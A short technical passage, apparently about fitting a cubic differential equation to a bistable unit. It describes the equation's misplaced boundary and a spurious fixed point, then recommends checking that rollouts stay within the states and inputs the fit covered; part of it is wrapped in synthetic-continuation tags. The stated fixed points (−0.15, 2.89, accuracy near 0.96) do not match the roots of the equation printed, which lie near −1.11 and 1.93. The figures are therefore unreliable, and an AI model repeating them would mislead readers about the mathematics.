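
dδ/dt = −0.834δ − 0.319δ² + 0.388δ³

This equation is accurate near 0.96, but it puts the boundary at −0.15 and has no second stored value, so states below −0.15 diverge towards minus infinity. It also has a false unstable fixed point at 2.89, an example of the invented features that Versteeg and colleagues describe.

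An analyst could easily mistake this error for a problem with the input terms. If a negative pulse pushed the state below the boundary, the real unit would settle at −0.96 and the fitted equation would diverge, even if its pulse term were exactly right. The analyst should therefore record which states and inputs the fit covered and check whether each rollout stays within them.
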